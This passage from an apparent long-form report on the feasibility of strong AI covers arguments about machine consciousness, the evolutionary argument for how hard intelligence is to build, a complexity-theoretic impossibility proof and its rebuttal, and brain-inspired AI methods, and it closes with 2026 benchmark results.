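3. They replace a neighbouring neuron, remove the converters between the two chips, and continue until Dave has no neurons left. He behaves normally throughout.
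4. Dave started with vivid experiences, such as the bright red and yellow shirts at a basketball game, and is now just like Robot. His experiences must have either vanished suddenly or faded.
5. If they vanished suddenly, swapping a single neuron made all the difference. Chalmers knows of no other law of nature with such a jump in it.
6. If they faded, then somewhere in the middle is a man, call him Joe, who sees only a tepid pink. Joe says that the shirts are bright red, and believes it. He reasons as well as Dave ever did, but he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing.
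7. Chalmers finds both possibilities much harder to believe than that the experiences never went away, in which case Robot is conscious after all.

The same steps lead to Searle's room. Each neuron is replaced with a tiny person who follows that neuron's rules, and then one person gradually takes over everyone's work, keeping written records of each neuron's state. Chalmers accepts that this system would have experiences if it kept the brain's causal organization. The person doing the work needn't share those experiences, just as Searle needn't understand Chinese.

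A second argument concerns whether Robot might see blue where Dave sees red. If so, there must be two stages between Dave and Robot that differ in no more than a tenth of the brain but at which colours look noticeably different. Surgeons could then give Dave a switch between that tenth of his brain and its silicon copy. Each time he flipped it, the colour he saw when looking at an apple would change, but he would notice nothing. Chalmers thought this even less believable than Joe's case, though he later judged the fading argument stronger.

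### Where critics get off

Chalmers offers these thought experiments as reasons to find functionalism plausible, not as proof. A critic can reject the second step by denying that a chip could do everything a neuron does. *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) cites Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao for the possibility that only neurons and similar cells could reproduce a brain's organization. This wouldn't refute Chalmers, who claims only that a silicon copy would have the same experiences if it had the same organization, but it would make his claim much less useful to anyone planning to build one.

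Searle objected to the idea that Joe would be mistaken about his own experience. In a 1992 version of the story, you go blind as chips replace your neurons and want to cry out, but you hear your own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that there is nowhere in the brain for this panic to happen, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before and Searle surely doesn't attribute the panic to the chips.

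Block's 2023 objection is harder to answer. Chalmers says that Joe can't be badly wrong about his experience because nothing in him is malfunctioning. Block replies that if Joe sees pink and sincerely reports bright red, his ability to examine his own experience is malfunctioning. Chalmers calls Joe healthy because his organization matches Dave's, which assumes that organization is what matters. Mogensen agrees that this part of the argument needs a firmer basis, though he wouldn't be surprised if someone supplied it. Performing the surgery wouldn't help much, since Robot would report vivid experiences whether or not it had any.

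Mogensen's own solution is that consciousness may have a vague boundary. Suppose that seeing the game is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and that it has to be *brain* activity, much as water has to be H₂O. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear whether the thing producing it is still a brain. Halfway through, there is no definite answer to whether Joe is having Dave's vivid experience, and he definitely isn't having a different one. He therefore doesn't see pink, and no single replacement switches his experience off. This solution is coherent, and it shows that someone who already holds a biological theory of consciousness can keep it, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to adopt one.

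### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory leads to a different objection to digital minds, because it allows for conscious silicon machines. Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, proposed that consciousness is a system's capacity to integrate information, measured by a quantity called Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ is the information that a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately.

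If two on/off switches copy each other at every tick of a clock, knowing both settings tells you both settings at the next tick. Knowing only one switch's setting tells you nothing about what that switch will do next, so the pair carries information that its parts lack. If each switch instead keeps its own setting, you can predict each one by looking at it alone, so the pair adds no information. The real calculation is more complicated and has changed between versions of the theory.

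Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, use the theory to explain why the cerebral cortex gives rise to consciousness while the cerebellum, which has more neurons, does not. Under the theory, a feed-forward system, in which signals never loop back, has zero Φ and so is not conscious. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that a feed-forward system can implement any input-output function. The theory therefore implies that for any conscious system there could be an unconscious one that behaves the same way.

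Copying the internal dynamics doesn't solve the problem either. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three small networks whose overall states change according to the same rule. By Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition, each emulates the others. But the networks are physically connected in different ways, and the theory assigns them different amounts of consciousness and splits one of them into separate pieces. The paper concludes that a computer might emulate every function of a conscious human "without experiencing anything", or at least anything much like what people experience. According to *The Problem with Phi*, a critique of the theory, Tononi and Koch have claimed that an electronic device with connections and dynamics like the brain's would be conscious, while a brain emulation on a conventional computer would not.

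Dave could thus keep his experiences when chips replace his neurons, provided the chips affect one another as the neurons did. But he would lose most or all of those experiences if engineers moved the chips' work into a program on one ordinary computer. Chalmers can repeat his argument for this change by moving the work across one piece at a time. A defender of the theory would then have to accept that Dave's experiences fade or vanish while he goes on sincerely describing them.

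The theory is also difficult to test on machines, since two systems that behave identically will pass and fail all the same tests. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) argues that the outcome of the dispute will depend on how well each theory explains human consciousness. That seems the right evidence to use, but brains differ from computers in many ways at once, so a theory could fit every human case and still be wrong about which difference matters for consciousness.

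### Biological views

The neuroscientist Anil Seth opens his book *Being You* with an imagined offer (recounted in Lundh, 2026, *“Being You. A New Science of Consciousness” by Anil Seth*). A scientist will replace your brain with a machine that is its equal in every way, so nobody could tell the difference from outside. The machine won't decay, so you might live forever, but the scientist can't guarantee that you will be conscious. For someone considering a person-preserving emulation of herself, whether it would be conscious matters more than anything it can do.

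Seth suspects that consciousness depends on being alive. A living body has to keep its temperature, chemistry and energy within narrow limits, and its brain constantly senses and regulates them. A computer can store a number for blood sugar, but it won't die if the number falls to zero. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* places Seth between the two camps, with a view he calls "substrate flexibility", on which consciousness might arise in different materials, though the material would still matter.

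*Can artificial systems become conscious?* accepts that simulated metabolism differs physically from metabolism, but replies that this doesn't show the difference matters to consciousness. An artificial heart differs physically from a natural one and still pumps blood. Biologists would need to find something that living processes contribute to experience and that a functional substitute can't, and they haven't. Functionalists also have something left to explain. *Does neural computation feel like something?* observes that the brain performs many computations that nobody feels, and it remains unclear why some are conscious and others aren't. Until somebody can explain that, it seems premature to be confident that an emulation would be conscious, or that it wouldn't.

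### Which sense of strong AI is at stake

This bears on strong AI in Searle's sense, the thesis that a computer with the right program is a mind. Searle said that a machine could obviously think, since people are machines. He thought that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like a human one could think too, and perhaps one with a different chemistry. But he denied that anything could think *solely* because it ran the right program. Chalmers later argued that the emulation argument still holds if intelligence means understanding, but for a digital emulation it holds only if Searle is wrong.

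The dispute hardly concerns strong AI in the sense of a machine that can do what people do. The Chinese room gives perfect answers by assumption, and Block's machine and the unconscious emulation also behave faultlessly by design. Searle even admitted that he could not resist crediting a convincing enough robot with a mind until he learned that it was running a program.

Someone who expects machines to do every human job by 2040 therefore has no reason to change that date if she learns that the machines will feel nothing. Learning that the jobs require living cells would give her a reason, but doubts about silicon neurons don't show that they do, because strong AI doesn't have to copy a brain.

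## What evolution's success says about how hard intelligence is to build

Engineers can learn from how brains evolved even if they don't want to copy one. Brains evolved without a designer. Random mutations made small changes to animals, and the changes that helped them leave more offspring became more common. If this process could produce human intelligence, engineers ought to manage it in less time, because they can plan ahead and learn from one another's mistakes.

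The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that the existence of several intelligent species should give us "great confidence" that we can build intelligence "in short order" (quoted in Shulman and Bostrom's 2012 paper *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*). He compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people mastered it. But the existence of birds didn't indicate when people would build the first aeroplane, so the claim about "short order" needs other evidence.

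Chalmers put the argument more formally. His first premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and his second is that if evolution could do that, people can produce AI before long. He concludes that there will be AI before long unless something prevents it. He notes that a critic could say evolution had supernatural help, a history too complicated to duplicate, or enormous luck. He suggests adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that anyone who thinks evolution was extraordinarily lucky has to reject the first premise instead of the second. This makes the argument tidier, but it doesn't show that evolution needed little luck.

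### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom separate two arguments that are easy to run together. They call the first the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If it was non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

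They accept the first premise and are willing to grant the last. The third depends on confidence in engineers, which has to be justified outside the argument. But someone confident that engineers can solve even problems natural selection can't has no need to appeal to evolution.

The other version is the argument from evolutionary algorithms. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that generates many candidate solutions, tests them, and makes altered copies of the best ones. This argument keeps the first two premises and adds that computers will soon be fast enough to carry out as much selection on a human timescale as occurred in nature over the relevant part of evolutionary history. Anyone can check this argument with arithmetic because it relies on a specific method.

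Both versions need the premise that human intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. This premise is the weakest part of the case, though it sounds harmless because evolution did produce us.

### Why our own existence proves so little

Shulman and Bostrom contrast two possibilities. In one, many simple designs for intelligence exist, small improvements lead smoothly from the first nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life eventually produce beings like us. In the other, workable designs are so rare that human-level intelligence arises on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so in the second case we shouldn't expect human-level intelligence anywhere in it.

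Yet the inhabitants of any planet with intelligent life would find that evolution had produced them, however likely or unlikely that was. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only situations containing observers can be observed. Similarly, a reporter who interviews only lottery winners will find that everyone she interviews has won, whatever the odds were.

*Observer selection effects* lists coincidences that human intelligence may have depended on, including a moon that stabilises the planet, a giant neighbouring planet that deflects comets, and a chemical fluke that produced the first cells. Every intelligent species would find such coincidences in its past, so we can't infer from ours how common intelligence is. If Earth was one of the lucky few, evolution produced intelligence only once in a vast number of attempts, and engineers may not be able to make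 that many.

### Self-sampling and self-indication

The strength of this objection depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is that you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself among, such as humans or intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption (SIA) is that your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. People who accept SIA usually combine it with SSA.

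Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

With SSA alone, heads and tails were equally likely before you saw your room number. Everyone gets a low number if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred does if it landed tails. Your low number therefore makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101. With SIA, you start out thinking tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, because tails would create a hundred times as many people. The low number cancels that out, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

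In the case of the planets, the objection still holds under SSA. If your reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all of them will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, whether its evolution is easy or hard, so the discovery supports neither hypothesis. Under SIA, the objection almost disappears. Easy evolution would produce 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many civilisations like ours, so someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should now consider easy evolution 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as hard evolution. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if all the other evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that hard evolution was false.

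SIA favours hypotheses on which intelligence evolves easily, but our observations count against the easiest ones. If intelligence always appeared quickly, few civilisations would find, as we do, that theirs took billions of years. If it were everywhere, somebody might have colonised Earth before humans evolved. But easy evolution can still fit with our seeing no sign of other civilisations, since SIA favours explanations on which they arise often and hardly ever spread to other stars.

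It also implies that if you think there is any chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like you, you must become certain that it does, even without observing the universe. Shulman and Bostrom accept that some readers will find this objectionable, and those readers need to look at what happened on Earth.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The selection effect hides how hard a trait is to evolve only if observers need that trait in order to exist. Suppose you are undecided whether echolocation, which bats use to find things by sound, evolves on 1% of planets like ours or on all of them. Human beings would have evolved without bats, so nothing guaranteed that we would find echolocation on Earth. Finding it makes the second hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the first, even with SSA alone.

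The same reasoning applies to intelligence outside the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools and may be about as clever as the nonhuman great apes.

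Separate lines of descent sometimes evolve similar abilities independently, which biologists call convergent evolution. Humans could have existed even if octopuses had never become intelligent, so octopus intelligence is good evidence that getting from a worm's nervous system to memory, learning and tool use doesn't take extraordinary luck.

The evidence from other intelligent animals has limits, though. An octopus may use methods that work well for an octopus but can't be extended to human thought, just as a chess program may beat every human at chess and be no help with anything else. Evolution may also have needed luck earlier, to produce something that all these animals inherited. All animals with eyes, for example, use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, which their common ancestor already had, so eyes are a less clear case of repeated invention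 than they seem. Neurons evolved only once. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weaker evidence of difficulty than it looks, because the first species to get there may wipe out its rivals or take the place they would have occupied.

In slides on the subject, Shulman lists three remaining possibilities. Either human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from a flatworm-like ancestor, or there is a hard step between clever animals and humans, or that ancestor happened to have a brain design that was unusually easy to extend. Only the first would make the engineers' task straightforward, though the third wouldn't be so bad, since they can study animals that inherited the design.

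### The timing of the hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter used the age of the Earth to argue that intelligence is rare. Nobody can calculate how long intelligence typically takes to evolve, and we have no reason to expect that time to be close to how long a planet stays habitable, so it is probably much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we would expect to have appeared early, but evolution took about 4 billion of the roughly 5.5 billion years for which Earth can support life. If it is much longer, most planets like Earth become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves, and Earth is an exception.

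The timing of evolution can also limit how many unlikely steps there were. The economist Robin Hanson imagined people with one hour each to pick five locks by trial and error. The easiest lock takes a fraction of a minute on average, and the hardest takes a hundred hours. Nearly everyone fails, but the few who succeed spend roughly the same time on each hard lock, since anyone who spent longer on one ran out of time. The time left at the end is similar to the time spent on each hard lock, so a winner who finishes with twenty minutes to spare probably didn't face fifty hard locks.

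For planets, a "hard step" is one whose expected time is longer than the whole habitable period. If the steps must happen in order, the chance of completing n of them within time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Suppose Earth has 1.1 billion habitable years left out of 5.5 billion. Then, among planets where intelligence evolves at all, the share on which it evolves as early as it did here is:

(4.4 / 5.5)ⁿ = 0.8ⁿ

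With seven hard steps, the share is 21%, a figure Shulman and Bostrom take from Hanson. With twenty steps, it is about 1%, and with a hundred, about one in five billion. So there were probably only a few hard steps, although the calculation assumes Earth would have stayed habitable for as long as the sun allowed.

The recent past matters most to engineers. The human and chimpanzee lines separated about 6 million years ago, which is less than 0.2% of Earth's history. If a few hard steps are scattered over 4.4 billion years, two of them are very unlikely to fall in that period. Shulman and Bostrom conclude with high confidence that at most one hard step occurred in that time.

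A single lucky step in evolution could make intelligence harder to build than evolution's success suggests. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes a model in which intelligence has an easy part, which ordinary selection improves, and a hard part, which contains most of the complexity and appeared by luck. Before the hard part appeared, a crude substitute worked well enough in a narrow range of situations. A chimpanzee might therefore seem nearly human while lacking the part that is hardest to design.

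The hard-steps model limits how many hard steps there were but not how hard each one was, so a single step with odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would still fit the dates. Engineers can ignore that step if it was the origin of life, because they don't have to build a cell, but they may need to invent it themselves if it was the first neuron or something in the last 6 million years. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SSA gives the evolutionary argument mixed and perhaps moderate support. That seems fair, and most of the support comes from the evidence on octopuses and crows, because it covers the period after nervous systems appeared.

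### The cost of rerunning evolution

Even if human intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce, the argument from evolutionary algorithms works only if a computer can repeat the process. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that testing the candidates would take the most computation, because measuring a simulated animal's intelligence requires simulating its brain as it develops and learns. They therefore counted neurons to estimate the computing power needed.

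Shulman and Bostrom started their estimate of the total number of neurons with insects. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, roughly 10⁵, they would have 10²⁴ between them. This is generous, since most small insects have far fewer. Shulman and Bostrom then multiplied by ten to cover other animals, from tiny crustaceans to mammals, which gives 10²⁵. Before farming, all the humans alive had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them, less than a ten-millionth of that total.

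Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. To get through a billion years in one year, a computer would have to run the simulated animals 10⁹ times faster than life. The speed it needs is therefore:

10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × cost per neuron = 10³⁴ × cost per neuron

The cost per neuron is the number of FLOP/s needed to simulate one neuron at its natural speed, which depends on how much detail the model includes. Multiplying out the costs that Shulman and Bostrom list gives these totals:

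| Model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the whole rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Realistic electrical behaviour (Hodgkin–Huxley) | 1.2 million | about 10⁴⁰ |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | about 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | about 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom report a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The top matches the table, but the bottom is a thousand times lower than their stated inputs allow. The least demanding model they mention, at one FLOP/s per neuron, still gives a total of 10³⁴ FLOP/s. That correction is this report's own calculation, and they may have assumed a further reduction that they didn't describe.

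The correction affects one of their claims. They compared the range with Japan's K computer, which ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and which they called the most powerful in the world. They said that ordinary computers had been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful, and concluded that a century of such progress would not be enough. But a century at that rate would multiply computing power by about 10¹⁵, which would just about reach 10³¹. Their conclusion is right with the corrected figure of 10³⁴, since reaching that would take about 120 years, and reaching 10⁴⁴ would take nearly 190.

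This figure covers the computation needed to rerun evolution on one planet. If intelligence arose on Earth through exceptional luck, engineers would have to simulate many planets before one produced intelligent life. That possibility makes it harder to treat the figure as an upper limit, as Ajeya Cotra does with the "evolution anchor" in her forecasts. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* discusses this anchor.

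### How much engineers could skip

Natural selection is a very wasteful way to produce intelligence because it favors whatever helps animals survive and reproduce, whether or not that makes them more intelligent. A cleverer animal may need more food or take longer to grow up, and where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from being able to learn. Much of selection acts on other traits, as when parasites and immune systems keep evolving in response to each other. Mutations that have always been fatal also keep occurring, which adds to the waste.

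An engineer could avoid much of this. She could select directly for intelligence, give candidates gradually harder tests, and step in when they get stuck on a design that works fairly well but leads to nothing better. If a short test could show that a candidate was unintelligent, she also wouldn't have to simulate a lifetime of its brain activity.

Evolution worked in the real world, but a programmer has to simulate an environment for her candidates, which might take a lot of computing power or only a little. If intelligence can develop only in a physically realistic world, the simulation would need enormously more. Giving the candidates robot bodies would avoid the simulation, but robots move in real time, so repeating the important developments might take millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom think a simpler world designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a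 copy of nature. That is plausible, but nobody has evolved general intelligence in either kind of simulation.

Shulman and Bostrom acknowledged that little is known about the total saving, which could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Taking 25 off the corrected low end leaves 10⁹ FLOP/s, a ten-millionth of the K computer's speed. Taking 5 off the high end leaves 10³⁹, which is 10²³ times its speed. This range runs from trivial to hopeless, so it can't support a prediction, and Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the savings would be large enough to make this version of the argument work. The argument from problem difficulty remains. It doesn't depend on any of these numbers, mostly because its premise about engineers is too vague to use in a calculation.

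### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Instead of imitating evolution, engineers can train a system on examples of what people do, which is much closer to how modern AI works. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that this can't work in practice. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation, and so that a thinking machine is possible in principle, but they deny that anyone can find the right program by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

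A problem is tractable, in the technical sense used here, if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². At n = 100, a method that needs n² steps takes ten thousand, while one that needs 2ⁿ takes about 10³⁰. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that learning human-like behaviour is "NP-hard". Computer scientists generally believe that NP-hard problems are intractable, though nobody has proved it.

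They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes, each pairing a situation s with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her program A must fit in a memory of size K. Out of all possible behaviours B, some set Bₛ would be human-like in situation s, so a program that guessed at random would be right with probability |Bₛ|/|B|. She succeeds if

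Pr[A(s) is in Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

where n is the length of the description of a situation. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. She doesn't even have to succeed every time, only with a probability that meets the same modest standard. Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning, and prove that it is intractable by contradiction:

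1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a tractable method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Take a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and promises that either a small, efficient program predicts every label perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to say which.
3. Give these examples to Dr. Ingenia's method, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
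4. Test the program it produces on fresh examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program. If it beats chance, a perfect program exists; if not, none does.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance tractably. But the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so Dr. Ingenia can't have such a method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any system engineers build in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and will be at best a "decoy" that seems human until someone tests it rigorously. They add that building a mind one ability at a time wouldn't help, because a tractable way to make the pieces and join them would also be a tractable way to make the whole.

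### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, says the mistake is in applying Dr. Ingenia's method to the labelled strings. Her method only had to work on human behaviour, but the proof gives it examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. There is no reason to expect a method that works on human behaviour to work on those.

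The difference is large because human behaviour is highly structured. For instance, people playing chess nearly always make legal moves, which rules out a huge number of patterns. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that no practical method can learn to predict the output. The proof covers such functions because a computer can easily produce examples from them, but nobody has shown that human behaviour is similarly hard to learn to predict.

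Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would imply that some tasks machines can already learn are intractable. The mathematics stays the same if you replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs. The proof would then imply that learning to label those photographs is intractable, but neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The same reasoning would apply to learning whether a picture is brighter or darker than a fixed average, which is a very easy task. He argues that the proof establishes only that some efficiently computable functions can't be learned efficiently from examples, which computer scientists already knew.

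Guerzhoy doubts one possible defence, that people can follow any algorithm and so their behaviour includes the unlearnable cases. People have small working memories and do long calculations on paper, and the learning problem may become much easier if the data include those written steps. Someone could still construct an impossible case, such as predicting messages that a person has encoded with a secret random key, but failing at that wouldn't show that a machine lacked human-like intelligence.

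Any repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. No method is best for every problem, but a method can suit a particular one very well, as convolutional neural networks suit photographs. Children learn to behave like people from a limited number of examples, with whatever head start evolution has given them. Nobody has proved that engineers can't find the right biases for general intelligence, though Guerzhoy admits they may never do so.

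Guerzhoy seems right that the proof doesn't show what van Rooij and colleagues claim. He doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees with them that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable.

Even a sound version of the theorem would leave some routes to strong AI open, because it concerns a machine that learns to act like a person from samples of human behaviour. Brain emulation would start from the structure of a brain instead, and evolution produced human intelligence without any such samples. Strong AI also doesn't have to act like a person.

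Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that AGI is impossible for a separate reason, which doesn't depend on the resources that learning requires. They claim that people are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, and that AGI would need models able to cope with open-ended, "non-ergodic" environments (roughly, ones where past experience isn't a reliable sample of what may happen next). But people manage in such environments without an accurate model of themselves or of the world, so Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that a machine needs one.

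## Copying the brain's functional structures

AI researchers have copied the brain selectively, much as the first aircraft designers copied birds' curved wings but not their feathers. They copied part of the layout of the visual system. They also devised a learning rule that the brain was later found to follow fairly closely. Today's most capable systems are based much less on the brain's anatomy, and some researchers think these systems will fall short of strong AI until engineers copy more of the brain.

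### From cats' brains to convolutional networks

In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats, the region at the back of the brain that handles signals from the eyes. Some neurons, which they called simple cells, responded to a bar of light only if it was at a particular angle and in a particular place. Others, the complex cells, were also selective for angle but responded to the bar anywhere within a small area. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each complex cell receives signals from several simple cells that respond to the same angle in slightly different places.

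The engineer Kunihiko Fukushima turned this into a program, the neocognitron, in 1980. Its layers of units that detect a pattern alternate with layers of units that tolerate changes in the pattern's position. Convolutional neural networks, which dominated computer vision in the 2010s, use the same basic design.

Given a row of six pixels with brightness 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9, a simple edge detector subtracts each pixel from the one on its right. The result is 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, so the detector responds only at the edge. A unit in the next layer takes the largest of those numbers, 9. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the detector gives 0, 0, 0, 9, 0, and the unit's output is still 9. Later layers do the same with combinations of edges, then with combinations of those, until some units respond to whole objects wherever they appear.

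The layout of convolutional networks came from the brain, but their shared detectors and training method did not. A convolutional network uses the same detector at every point in the image, so anything it learns about edges in one corner applies everywhere. Neurons can't do this, because a synapse in one patch of cortex can't copy its strength to another patch. Engineers also trained these networks by backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, point out that attempts to explain how a brain could use backpropagation conflict with several facts of neurobiology.

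### Dopamine and the surprise of a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system through rewards instead of correct answers. One of its main methods, temporal-difference learning, compares what the system expected with what it got. The difference is the reward-prediction error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, V(now) is the total future reward the system predicted a moment ago, and V(next) is the total it predicts from now on. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The system then adds αδ to V(now), where α sets how fast it learns.

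Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and a monkey always gets a drop of juice one second later. Let the juice be worth 1, with γ = 1 and α = 0.5. On the first trial the monkey expects nothing after the light, so the juice produces an error of 1 and the value of the light rises to 0.5. On the second trial the error at the juice is 0.5 and the value rises to 0.75. After many trials the value is close to 1 and the juice produces almost no error. But the monkey still can't predict the light, so the error of 1 now occurs when the light comes on. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, the error at that moment is 0 − 1 = −1.

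Wolfram Schultz's recordings from monkeys in the 1990s showed this pattern in neurons that release the chemical dopamine. The neurons fired when a monkey received unexpected juice. Once the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, they fired at the signal instead of the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due.

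Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had developed this method in the 1980s, partly from psychologists' theories of how animals learn, without copying it from dopamine neurons. Neuroscientists later recognised it in Schultz's data. In 2020, Dabney and colleagues took a newer AI method that learns a range of possible rewards instead of one average. They predicted that some dopamine neurons would encode more optimistic reward predictions than others, and found this in recordings from mice. Both cases are some evidence that the brain's solution is a natural one, and that engineers don't strictly need to study the brain to find it.

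### Replaying the past

The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, contains neurons that each fire when an animal is in a particular place. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that neurons that had fired together while rats explored tended to fire together again while the rats slept. Later studies found that the hippocampus replays whole routes in order, much faster than the rat ran them.

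DeepMind's program for playing Atari video games, which Mnih and colleagues described in 2015, used a similar method called experience replay. The program stored its recent moves and their results, and learned from random samples of these memories. If it had learned only from the latest frames, which look alike, it might have adjusted to one part of the game and lost what it had learned about another.

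Mnih and colleagues called experience replay biologically inspired, but the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had proposed it in 1992, before Wilson and McNaughton's recordings. The program also shuffles its memories to break the connections between neighbouring moments, while the hippocampus often replays them in order. Replay may serve the same purpose in both, but the resemblance is too loose to show that it works in AI *because* it works in rats.

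### Attention and the transformer

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017 to improve translation. The design did not come from brain anatomy, but its main operation, attention, builds on an idea from psychology. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* reports that Yoshua Bengio and his co-workers were impressed by how people concentrate on one thing and block out the rest, and built a similar filter into neural networks in the early 2010s.

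In "The dog dropped the ball because it was slippery", a network has to connect "it" with "ball". If the filter picked one word and discarded the others, backpropagation couldn't trace an error back through such an abrupt choice. Bengio and others therefore adapted the borrowed idea to suit backpropagation, which brains probably don't use. Their *soft* attention might take 80% of its information from "ball" and 20% from "dog". Every word contributes, and the weights can change smoothly during training.

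Transformers have since replaced convolutional networks in much of computer vision too. A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares and lets every square attend to every other, without the layout that Fukushima copied from cats' visual systems. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2021), Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that it did slightly worse than convolutional networks when they trained both on about a million images, but matched or beat them after training on between 14 million and 300 million. So the copied layout helped when there was less training data, but enough data could make up for not having it.

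### What current systems do, and what they lack

By 2026 transformers could do a good deal of skilled work. METR, which tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

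ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best frontier model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on another that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the text it is currently working with.

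These scores make it hard to argue that a system needs the brain's anatomy to handle anything new, but current systems still learn differently from people. A model can use an example in its context, but its connections normally don't change after training, so it doesn't retain what it learned once the context is gone. In its account of an AI summit, the software company Workday quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton as saying that current networks lack "fast weights", which Workday presents as his bet on the future of neural nets. These are connections that change quickly to store recent information, as some synapses do.

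Continuing to train the model on each new thing isn't a good substitute, because changes that help with the new task overwrite connections that an older task relied on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Language models also need far more examples than people do. Leadholm and colleagues note that these models are trained on orders of magnitude more language than any child hears.

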